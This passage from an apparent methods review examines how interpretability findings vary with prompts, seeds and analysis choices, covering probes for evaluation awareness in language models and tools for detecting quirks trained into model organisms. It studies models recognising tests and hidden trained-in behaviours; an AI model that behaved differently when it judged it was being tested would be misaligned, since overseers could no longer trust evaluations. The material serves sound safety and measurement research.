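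| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 times |

Framing matters more than items in all three families, but how much more varies greatly. The figures are also point estimates from very few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applied generalizability theory to safety benchmarks, estimated a coefficient of 0.251 from five models, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The ordering of the components in Noël's study is therefore more credible than exact values such as 0.018.

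The same caution applies to his estimate of how many framings a study needs. Noël calculates that reaching a coefficient of 0.80, a common target, would take about nine framings if models differ as much as the published scores suggest, and ten if they differ as much as he measured in OLMo-2. But his 36 pairs come from only 12 texts, so they aren't independent. Treating them as independent raises the coefficient of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629. When he analyses the two groups of framings separately, as the design requires, the estimate rises to 56 evaluation framings.

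### Choices that a method description leaves out

Two teams could use the same framing and still get different scores. A description of the method may leave open which layers to consider when choosing the best one, whether to leave out the start marker and blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts and how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published description. Differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component, including the interaction between model and framing.

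A change in line breaks alone reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results. During the project, saving the prompts in a spreadsheet format changed the characters that mark the end of a line, so the models split the text into tokens differently.

Noël wrote all 12 versions himself, so they show what a description permits rather than how much laboratories actually differ. Released code can settle many of these questions, and both earlier groups released theirs. But Manek's notebook includes code for presenting the prompts either as a system instruction or as a user message, with no record of which produced the published numbers. Noël also found two files from the two studies that seem to store layers and items in swapped order, and the sign of a published size trend depends on which order is right. He has contacted both groups and takes no position on which it is.

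### A control direction with no information about evaluation

The 400 scoring items are easy to sort into test and deployment without any concept of evaluation, because the test items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real user requests. Noël trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" pointed to a test and words such as "write" to deployment. A direction that picks up multiple-choice format could therefore score well.

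Noël tested how well a meaningless direction would do by keeping the published prompts and method but randomly swapping the two labels within each question pair. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, the control direction is the average of sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The swaps remove the consistent difference between yes and no, and so the information about evaluation. Noël then picked the control's best layer, as is done for the real probe.

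He ran this control on four Qwen2.5 models, both with the system instruction and with the user message. The control's average score was between 70% and 116% of the value Manek had published. One model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the control's average with the system instruction, and two other models reached that threshold with the user message. The 7B model's published score of 0.190 was below the control's average in both versions (0.220 and 0.203).

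Nguyen and colleagues tested their random direction only at the layer where the real probe worked best, so its AUROC of 0.517 does not rule this problem out. A random direction will score much higher when the best of dozens of layers is selected and separation in either direction counts as success. Noël's control is the fairer comparison because the real probe's layer was also selected this way.

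Prompt format can also mislead trained probes. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained classifiers on a Llama model to separate benchmark questions from real chat messages. When she had another model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions, the standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. It classified none of the conversational test items as evaluation. Rewriting chat messages in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe responds to layout rather than style.

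Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational test items. This shows that a probe need not classify by format. However, the conversational test items came from a different dataset than the chat messages, so the probe may have learned to recognise which dataset a text came from rather than its purpose.

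Heidari and colleagues got a more favourable result with six models of 7 to 49 billion weights. Their 16 prompt pairs match in topic, style and length, and the best layer of every model had an AUROC above 0.7 on unseen benchmark prompts and real conversations. They report that random directions did not explain this result. This is reasonable evidence that the probe's direction carries more information than a random one, but the benchmark prompts and conversations still differed in topic, style and length. The probe's scores also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation at any layer was no higher than for random directions.

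### What remains of the two published claims

The size trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after the one correction Noël could make. He subtracted an estimate of the advantage deeper models get from having more layers to choose from, which lowered the correlation between score and size from 0.600 to 0.561. The label-swapping control would be a stronger test, but it would require running all 15 models again, including the one with 70 billion weights.

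Noël also questions whether the excluded Qwen models' scores are evidence of contamination. If the small Qwen models scored high because the benchmark was in their training data, they should score high with any framing. In his data, the smaller models outscored the larger ones with only 18 of the 36 pairs. The pattern is therefore not enough to identify contamination, which may still have occurred.

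Manek's claim about depth is harder to assess. AUROC was often nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the data could change which layer scored highest. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and across 83% in the worst case. He concludes that the method can't establish a shift in depth. But the change Manek found in Qwen2.5, from 97% of the way through the network to 2%, is much larger than the typical movement under resampling. Publishing the spread of best layers for each model would show whether the early and late groups are separate.

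Neither group has published a direct reply. Singh and Chaudhary, whose September 2026 paper appeared a month after Noël's, repeat the claim that evaluation awareness grows predictably with size and don't discuss Noël or Manek. Their layer scores rise with size within both Gemma 3 and Phi-3. However, they built their probes from essentially the same questions as the 2025 study, so this result repeats the earlier measurement without testing whether it holds for other wordings. They also asked models to explain why a text looked like a test, and models with fewer than 5 billion weights referred to its format or artificial content at least 90% of the time. That suggests one way the answer could depend on both wording and size.

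Noël criticises the measurement and doesn't claim that models fail to represent being evaluated. Interventions give more direct evidence on whether they do. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the evaluation side during generation, three of the four models more often mentioned being tested. The direction therefore affects what those models write, but it came from prompts that mention AI evaluators, so pushing along it could make a model mention testing even if the model hasn't recognised a test.

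## Whether looking inside a model avoids the limits of group averages

Experimental psychologists usually test many people because a single answer is noisy and repeating an experiment on the same person is difficult when the first attempt can affect the second. The group average is more precise than any one answer, but it may describe hardly anyone in the group.

Interpretability researchers have a much more convenient subject, because a trained model's weights stay the same between experiments. Researchers can also record its activations exactly and repeat an intervention on the same run as often as they like. For some claims, studying one model this closely makes averages over groups unnecessary.

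### Averages that describe few participants

At a livestock show in 1906, visitors guessed the weight of an ox, and Francis Galton calculated that their average guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the right answer. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, point out that only one visitor had guessed 1,197. The guesses ranged from under 1,000 pounds to over 1,400.

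The three psychologists reanalysed data from ten publications on moral and social judgement. For each published claim, they counted the participants whose own answers fitted it, and the share ranged from 3% to 50%. They had looked for such cases, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. In a survey of laypeople and researchers, 73% to 88% of respondents, depending on the group and the example, thought claims like these refer to at least a simple majority of the participants.

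One of the ten publications was partly McManus and colleagues' own work. It reported that people think better of someone who helps a stranger than of someone who helps a cousin, but that the order reverses when the helper has to choose between the two. The first half of this claim held for 51% of participants and the second half for 55%, but both held for only about 30%, so the two averages came partly from different people. McManus and colleagues also constructed three artificial datasets of 100 participants in which the usual tests supported every part of a claim but no participant fitted the whole claim.

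Noise could account for some of the gap. If every participant held both views, but each view independently had a 20% chance of not showing in their answers, only 64% would appear to fit the pattern. McManus and colleagues ran four experiments to remove possible sources of noise, for example by letting participants see all the stories before judging any of them. The share who fit the pattern stayed between 17% and 27%. The experiments rule out several specific explanations but not noise in general, because estimating how many people really show a pattern takes many trials per person.

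### What exact access to one model provides

People who rate several stories in a row may give their highest rating too early or forget how they rated the first story. A language model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next unless the researcher includes it, so the model is the same for the thousandth prompt as for the first.

Researchers can also observe both outcomes of an experiment on the same individual in the same situation. A doctor who gives a patient a drug can't observe what would have happened to that patient on that day without it, which is why drug trials compare groups. The subject-tracking team can run "The book on the table" with and without the replaced activation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe this with a structural causal model, a set of variables in which a definite function computes each variable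 from others. In a neural network the variables are the activations, the functions are the network's own operations, and only the input comes from outside. If do(V = v) stands for setting activation V to the value v, the effect on output Y for input u is

effect(u) = Y(u; do(V = v)) − Y(u)

In medicine or economics, researchers have to infer the functions from data. Here they have the code. If M falls from 0.60 to 0.15, the effect of that replacement on that sentence in that run is −0.45. The number has no standard error because the team hasn't sampled anything. Repeating the experiment gives the same result, apart from numerical differences between machines. (These are usually small, but Chen and colleagues found that changing the type of graphics processor could shift a feature graph about as much as a new seed.)

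Researchers can also examine a minority run as closely as a typical one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could reach perfect accuracy on these strings by checking the nesting or by counting. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers in the wrong order. A model that checks nesting rejects them all and scores 100%, while one that only counts accepts them all and scores 0%.

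Of the 90 models with a single layer, 18 did neither. They accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings began with a closing parenthesis. If the other 72 all scored 0%, the mean would be 11%, a score that none of the 90 would have. All 18 were among the 30 single-layer models trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early in training survived in them, since most single-layer models seemed to pass through a similar phase. They inferred the rule from the models' answers to individual strings but did not locate the circuit.

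### Averages inside a single model

A claim about one sentence in one run is exact, but few people want to know about only one sentence. If the team claims that a head carries the subject's grammatical number, the claim is about sentences in general, so the team has to sample sentences and average over them. The effects differ from prompt to prompt, as the edge scores in GPT-2 small did, so the average may describe few of the prompts, just as a group average may describe few of the people in the group.

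Suppose the team measures how much M falls when it replaces the output of head A or head B.

| Sentence | Fall with head A replaced | Fall with head B replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both heads contribute to agreement on average, but they never do so in the same sentence. A circuit containing both would combine parts from different cases, which is the same flaw as in the claim about strangers and cousins.

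The team is still better off than the psychologists. Each number in the table is exact, so the team can't blame a misfit on a careless answer, and it can count how many of its sentences fit the claim. It does have to do that count, because a mean effect per head hides the pattern as thoroughly as a mean over people does.

Counting doesn't help with kinds of input that are missing from the sample. Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their parenthesis models to spread its attention evenly over the preceding symbols. Accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on strings like the training data, but the intervention had substantial effects on the test strings. The effects on the two kinds of strings had a correlation of only 0.24 across models. Someone who tested only familiar strings would have concluded, even from exact measurements, that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

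Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. They haven't shown this directly. Whatever the reason, if disabling a component has no effect on one kind of input, that is weak evidence about its role on another.

### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity apparently predicted the emotional content of the pictures. A scan measures so many locations that some will match the pictures by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

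Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues ran a similar demonstration on a BERT model whose weights were entirely random. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to tell positive sentences from negative. The probe did better than guessing on sentences left out of its training, although the network itself had never been trained.

The apparent signal in the salmon was noise, which a proper correction removes. A random network, however, does contain information about its input, because it turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn from labelled examples which activations go with praise. So even when activations are recorded exactly and the finding is reproducible, it may still not be evidence of anything the model learned.

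The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose in *Dead Salmons* is to compare the trained network with random copies of itself. They give the same architecture new random weights B times, apply the same method to each copy, and count how many copies score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the conventional 5% level only if it beats every copy. For sentiment, all layers of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none passed this test. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

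BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite failing the test. A single random copy that does as well as the trained network raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. The trained network's advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers. Testing more copies would show whether those layers rank in the top few per cent compared with random copies or are merely above average.

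It also matters which parts of the random copies are randomised. In a third experiment, the researchers used the probe to recover the geographical location of places from Pythia-160M. They kept the trained token embeddings, which already carry some geographical information, and randomised only the layers above them. This tests what those layers add, whereas randomising everything would test what the whole model learned. By the final layers, the probe did better on the trained model than on the random copies.

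So the researchers still needed a comparison group, 20 random, untrained networks, to interpret a probe score from one network. Méloux and colleagues add that beating random networks is a very low bar. They also cite work in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks.

### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, meaning that complete data would leave only one candidate explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate.

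The researchers found more than one acceptable explanation at every stage. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. When they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

A small invented example shows how this can happen even with perfect measurements. Suppose a neuron depends on two inputs, A and B, and has these activations:

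| A | B | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0.0 |
| False | True | 0.4 |
| True | False | 0.6 |
| True | True | 1.0 |

If researchers treat the neuron as "on" above 0.2, it computes "A or B". With a cut-off of 0.5 it computes "A", and with 0.8 it computes "A and B". The table is complete and correct, so more data can't settle which description is right. The researchers would have to look at how the rest of the network uses the neuron's value, and even that may not single out one cut-off.

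Networks this small can't show how often the problem arises in language models. An explanation of a larger model has more behavior to account for, but the model also has more components that can stand in for one another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows that the problem can arise in language models, since its two IOI subgraphs both answered every prompt correctly but shared few edges.

*Dead Salmons* offers a way to state when an explanation is identifiable. It treats an explanation e as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, such as what happens to the output if someone disables a certain head. Write q(C) for the network's true answer to question q, Sₑ(q) for the answer that follows from the explanation, and D for the size of the error. With questions drawn from a distribution μ, the expected error is

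L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))], with q drawn from μ

An explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. One replacement has a single effect on a given sentence, but the claim "This head is the mechanism for agreement" requires choosing among candidate explanations. If a second head did the same job, another candidate would be equally good, and the explanation would not be identifiable.

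Researchers can narrow the candidate explanations by asking questions on which they disagree, or by allowing fewer candidates, for example only small circuits. Méloux and colleagues call their framework tentative. They also argue that non-identifiability is the common cause of most failures in the field, but they infer this from many published failures and do not prove it. The sentiment probe on random BERT may be an exception, since it seems to need a better baseline more than a better choice among explanations.

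*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes two reproducible interpretations of a translation model. In one, the model uses a person's profession as a proxy for gender, and in the other it uses gender directly. The two interpretations lead to different predictions for unfamiliar inputs, and only testing those predictions can show which interpretation should guide a correction to the model.

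### Predicting a run's behaviour from its attention

Li, Saphra and colleagues made predictions of this kind for a population of models. They asked whether a model's attention patterns on familiar strings of parentheses would show which rule it applies to unfamiliar ones.

The 270 models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. The team trained 15 models for each of these 18 combinations, using five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order often shifted accuracy on the test strings by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90.

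Checking whether a string is properly nested means looking for any point where more parentheses have closed than opened. The researchers looked for heads whose attention at the end of the string separates the symbols at such points from the rest. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly applied the nesting rule to the test strings. Only 68% of the models that applied the rule had such a head, so the absence of one was less informative. The team tested the method on new models by using AUROC to compare how well three predictors separated models that applied the rule from the rest.

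| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the fitting data included a model's combination of depth and weight decay, its training settings were more useful than its attention patterns. For a combination absent from the fitting data, the training settings were almost useless, but the attention patterns still helped. That comparison uses only the six combinations that produced both kinds of model.

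The team's other experiment is closer to a pure test of seeds. It used 79 transformers that had learned to turn English statements into questions, a task that Zhao and colleagues also used. The models differed essentially only in starting weights and data order. The relevant pattern was a head that attends to the main auxiliary verb. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% applied the hierarchical rule to unfamiliar sentences, and these made up 85% of all the models that applied it. The percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67%, applied the rule. The head is therefore a useful but modest clue, since finding it raises the estimated chance that a model applies the rule from 67% to 76%, while not finding it lowers that chance to about 40%.

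Whether the heads cause the behaviour is less clear. In the question models, disabling them changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The parenthesis models had two main types of hierarchical head:

- Violation-detecting heads attend more to the symbols where the nesting is broken. Flattening attention in models with these heads lowered their accuracy on the test strings, as one would expect if the heads help to apply the rule.
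- Sign-matching heads attend to those symbols only if the whole string has more closing than opening parentheses, and otherwise attend to the rest. Flattening attention in models with these heads raised accuracy. The heads accompany the nesting rule but seem to interfere with it.

The finding about sign-matching heads holds when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as the prediction does, flattening attention tended to lower accuracy for both types of head. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to the broken symbols on the test strings, which may explain part of the difference. The pattern used for prediction therefore conflicts less with the causal evidence than the headline finding suggests.

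Li and colleagues don't regard a causal link as necessary, because their aim is to predict behaviour. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers learn from correlations between traits, and where editing a single gene can disturb unrelated processes. Prediction is a sensible aim for someone deciding whether to trust a model on new data. But a correlation between a head and a rule exists only across models, so the researchers couldn't have learned that the pattern predicts anything by measuring attention in a single model, however exactly.

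### How the training recipe changes what tools can find

Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are language models trained to have a particular behaviour. Because the researchers know the behaviour in advance, they can check whether a tool finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the result depends on how the behaviour was trained in.

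They gave models of about a billion weights one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. Using two base models and seven training methods, they produced 61 model organisms. Six methods add the quirk after ordinary training, using example conversations, invented documents or DPO, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh, which is more realistic, builds the quirk into the data for the original DPO stage.

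A quirk that a model shows more often may be easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until the organisms with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, within 6 percentage points of the realistic version in nearly all cases. They then applied four tools:

- Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering, which here adds the average difference between the organism's activations and those of its base model, to exaggerate whatever the training changed.
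- The logit lens, which turns the activations at any layer directly into scores for possible tokens.
- The Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

For most combinations of quirk and tool, success differed substantially between training methods. The methods did not rank consistently across quirks, tools and base models, although the realistic method was usually among the hardest for oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated text, which earlier work had found to hide a quirk, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Even new training data for the same quirk and method changed the scores.

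The team also trained 96 student models, which learned a quirk from conversations written by another organism or by a model instructed to show it. Oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% in organisms the team trained directly. The rate was 5.6% for students of DPO-trained teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style that leaves an easily detectable trace, and that students lack this trace because they learn from a teacher's ordinary answers.

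The team also trained the cake-baking organisms with three data orders, and the scores varied much less between orders than between methods. This is some evidence that the main result isn't due to the choice of seed. But the tools generally did poorly on that quirk, so its scores had less room to vary, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other two quirks.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, offer a partial explanation for the differences between recipes, which is that some recipes damage the model's other abilities. Two of the cake-baking organisms each showed the quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. Across 19 of the organisms, the success of the logit lens correlated with MMLU scores (0.76) and with the quality of chat answers (0.61). These 19 organisms cover only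 three quirks, so differences between the quirks may account for part of the correlations.

Wang and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with DPO in a separate set of 80 organisms, which made decisions by a hidden rule. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose general abilities improved most. The researchers tried nine tools and report this link for the logit lens, so it may not apply to the others.

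In both studies, the recipe affected what a tool could find, but the results on realism differed. Szablewski and colleagues found that the most realistic training made quirks harder to detect with oracles and steering, while Wang and colleagues found that organisms closer to their base model were easier to read with the logit lens. Both findings may be right, because a quirk's origin in training and the abilities a model retains are different kinds of realism. A tool's success on one organism is weak evidence about its success on another, however many activations the researchers record.

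### What has to vary for each claim

The subject-tracking team could make any of four claims from the same experiment. Each broader claim requires all the variation that the narrower ones do, plus more.

| Claim | Example | What the team has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| This run on this input | Replacing this head's output lowers M by 0.45 on "The book on the table" | Nothing, if it specifies the intervention completely |
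| This run in general | Heads in layer 5 of this model track the subject | Sentences, including new patterns; the settings of the analysis and any seed of the tool; for a claim about what the model learned, random networks as a baseline |
| This training recipe | Models trained this way develop heads that track the subject | The starting weights and the order of the data, over many runs |
| Language models | Language models develop heads that track the subject | Architecture, size, training data and training method, with several runs of each |

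## Statistical and reporting practices that make variation visible

A standard error can hide a shortage of runs or prompts if it measures only the kind of variation that the researchers sampled well.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a common error in experiments on language, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers test people on a sample of words, analyse the results as if no other words existed, and draw a conclusion about words in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment Clark used to explain the fallacy.

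Suppose people type nouns and verbs equally fast. One researcher picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs at random, and her nouns happen to be slightly easier to type. If she tests enough people, she will find a statistically significant advantage for nouns, and anyone who repeats the experiment with her word list will probably find it too. A second researcher picks other words and finds an equally significant advantage for verbs. Each result holds for the 40 words tested but not for nouns and verbs in general, and testing more people would only make both researchers more confident in their mistaken general conclusions.

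An effect is fixed when a claim covers only the cases in the experiment, and random when those cases are a sample from a larger population. Analysing a random effect as though it were fixed is called the fixed-effect fallacy.

Ball and colleagues showed how large the resulting error can be by asking GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appears in a list of mangoes and peaches. On 500 random 20-item lists per condition, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list, and 76.2% of the time when a reworded question came after it. With the original question first, replacing the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy to 29.6%. The usual 95% margin of error for 500 trials at this accuracy is about four percentage points, but it covers only the random choice of lists, so Ball and colleagues call it a lower bound on the true margin. The same limitation applies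 to newer models, however well they count.

In interpretability, the training run is often the equivalent of the word list. Another team that downloads the same weights will confirm the result, even if a run with a different seed would show the opposite.

### Seeds and prompts as random effects

A mixed-effects model is a regression that contains both fixed and random effects. Suppose the subject-tracking team scores every run on every sentence pair, where the score is the share of the agreement effect that disappears when it patches the heads in layer 5. The model for run i and pair j is

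yᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + pⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all possible seeds and prompts, which is the fixed effect the team wants to know. The seed effect sᵢ is the amount by which run i scores above or below that average on all prompts, and the prompt effect pⱼ is the same for pair j on all runs. The interaction cᵢⱼ is whatever remains, for example because run 3 relies on other heads when the sentence contains a relative clause. (Generalizability theory divides up the variance in the same way.)

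With S seeds and P prompts, the variance of the mean score is

Var(mean) = σ²(seed)/S + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(interaction)/(S × P)

and its square root is the standard error. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.10 for seeds, 0.05 for prompts and 0.05 for the interaction.

| Seeds | Prompts | Variance from seeds | From prompts | From interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.002000 | 0.000025 | 0.000005 | 0.045 |
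| 5 | 1,000 | 0.002000 | 0.0000025 | 0.0000005 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.000500 | 0.000025 | 0.00000125 | 0.023 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely changes the standard error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only five seeds. Using four times as many seeds would halve the standard error. If the team kept five seeds and used only 25 prompts, it would rise only to 0.046.

If the team treated its 500 scores as independent observations, it would calculate a standard error of 0.005, about eight times too small for a claim about the training recipe. With these numbers, 0.005 is also the correct standard error for a narrower claim about how these five runs would score on new sentences of the same kind.

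A second problem with five seeds is that the team has to estimate the spread between seeds from only five values. A 95% interval for the mean is then about ±2.8 standard errors instead of the usual ±2, which gives ±0.13. With 20 seeds it is ±0.05. The estimate of the spread is also imprecise. If seed effects follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.10 from five runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.29.

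The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the team's 100 pairs come from four templates, and scores depend on the template, the team has sampled only four sentence patterns. It should then add template as another random effect and divide that effect's variance by four.

Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, used language models to study how learners extend a new verb from one construction to another. They trained a network of 8.4 million weights on speech addressed to children, using five seeds. They then taught each run the invented verb "pilked" from a short example, such as one in which Jenny pilked something to a boy, and measured the probability it gave to sentences like "I pilked you a present". Their main analysis has random effects for the seed, the template of the introductory sentence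 and the individual item. The same analysis would work if the outcome were a patching score instead of a probability.

One result in the paper shows how little the number of prompts can matter. Misra and Kim used 36,288 example sentences to compare learning in the two directions between these constructions, and report t(4.15) = 6.11. The 4.15 is the degrees of freedom, which is roughly how much independent information the estimate of error rests on. It is close to four, the number of seeds minus one.

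That only happens if the analysis lets the effect itself differ between seeds. Another of their tests, on verbs the models already knew, has 2,794 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it let seeds differ in their overall level but not in the size of the effect. If the subject-tracking team compares layer-5 heads with other heads, its analysis needs a random effect for each run's average score and another that lets the difference between the two groups of heads vary from run to run. Otherwise the standard error may again be far too small.

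### How many runs it takes to see a minority

Mixed-effects models usually assume that the seeds form a single bell-shaped distribution. If the runs fall into two groups instead, the team will learn of the smaller group only if at least one of its runs belongs to it. When a share p of all possible runs has some pattern, the probability that n independent runs all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of runs with the pattern | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
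|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |

Five runs, a common number in papers that use several seeds at all, miss a pattern present in a fifth of runs about a third of the time. The two unstable runs among the fifty PolyPythias make up 4% of the total, and a researcher would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a pattern that rare. (Both were among the ten largest models, so the share may depend on size.)

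The same formula shows how much we can conclude when runs agree. If all five of the team's runs contain subject-tracking heads, up to 45% of all possible runs could still lack them, at the 95% confidence level. With ten runs out of ten, that upper limit falls to 26%.

One unusual run is also weak evidence of how common such runs are. If one of 14 runs lacks the heads, the 95% interval for the true share is about 0.2% to 34%. Showing that runs form two distinct groups, for example with the dip test, takes many more runs than finding the first member of the smaller group.

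### Resampling runs and examples together

The bootstrap is an alternative to the mixed-effects model that doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. The ordinary version resamples one thing at a time, usually the test examples. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples training runs and test examples together, to analyse their 25 BERT runs:

1. Put the results in a table with a row for each test example and a column for each run.
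2. Draw as many columns as the table has, with replacement. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw as many rows as the table has, also with replacement.
4. Calculate the score of each drawn run on the drawn examples, and average over the runs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000.

The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates how far the original average could be off because the numbers of runs and examples are limited. To compare two training procedures, researchers calculate the difference between them in every round. The p-value for the claim that the second is better is the share of rounds in which it does worse.

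How researchers resample runs depends on the design of the experiment. In a paired design, each run of the second procedure starts from a run of the first, as when researchers train every pretrained model a little further. Each round of resampling then uses the same runs and examples for both procedures, so a seed's shared effect on both scores largely cancels out in the difference. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds under both procedures and a seed's two scores correlate at 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with 0.14 without pairing.

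In an unpaired design, the two procedures have separate runs, perhaps because their architectures differ. Each round uses the same examples for both procedures but draws their runs separately. This treats their seed-related errors as independent, which is cautious unless those errors are negatively correlated. If one side of the comparison is a single released model, Sellam and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the procedure that has many runs and reporting where the single model falls. One run gives no estimate of how much that model would vary across runs.

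Their main example is a measure of gender bias, the correlation between a model's tendency to link male or female pronouns to an occupation and the actual gender balance of that occupation. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 runs. The researchers then trained every run for another 50,000 steps on text in which they randomly swapped gendered pronouns, and the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001 in the paired analysis). Someone comparing one run before the extra training with a different run after it could easily have seen an increase.

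Twenty-five new runs used the swapped text from the start, to test whether this would help more. Their average correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the runs that had received the extra training, and this comparison had to be unpaired.

| What the analysis resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Examples only | 0.053 |
| Runs and examples | 0.132 |

Resampling only the runs would have shown a clear improvement. The full analysis does not establish whether there was one, because the test covers only 60 occupations and a different 60 might have given a different result.

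The Multi-Bootstrap's mathematical guarantee holds for large numbers of runs and examples, so the method is less reliable with the five or so runs available to most interpretability studies. In a second example, Sellam and colleagues compare five runs after one million and two million training steps and report p < 0.001 for an improvement of 0.7 percentage points on MNLI. But if longer training made no difference, all five runs would still improve by chance one time in 32. With so few runs, a p-value below 0.001 relies heavily on the bootstrap's approximation, so it would be safer to report the five differences as well.

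Their proof also applies to scores that are averages over examples. That includes the team's patching score but not a circuit, because a circuit comes from a search with a cut-off. For a circuit, the team has to rerun the whole search on each resampled set of prompts, as Méloux and colleagues did. To resample runs as well, the team would first have to match components across the runs.

### Why checkpoints do not count as extra runs

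The last ten of a single run's 154 checkpoints are not ten independent samples, because they all share the same starting weights and each has seen all the training text that the previous one had, in the same order. If the seed put the subject-tracking heads in layer 4, all ten checkpoints will probably have them there.

Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If the scores of any two samples from the same run have a correlation of ρ, then n of them carry as much information about the average over seeds as

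n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Ten late checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 runs.

In the preprint *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) examined a 124-million-parameter model whose training switched from one collection of web text to another after 17,600 steps. The same five heads met the criterion for induction heads before the switch and 8,000 steps after it, a Jaccard index of 1. Xu also trained a smaller model six times with different seeds to recall a code word mentioned earlier in a story. Xu's method picked four heads in the first of the eight layers in one run, but heads in the last three layers in the other five. Agreement between checkpoints therefore gives little idea of how far seeds will agree, although these two results come from different models and tasks.

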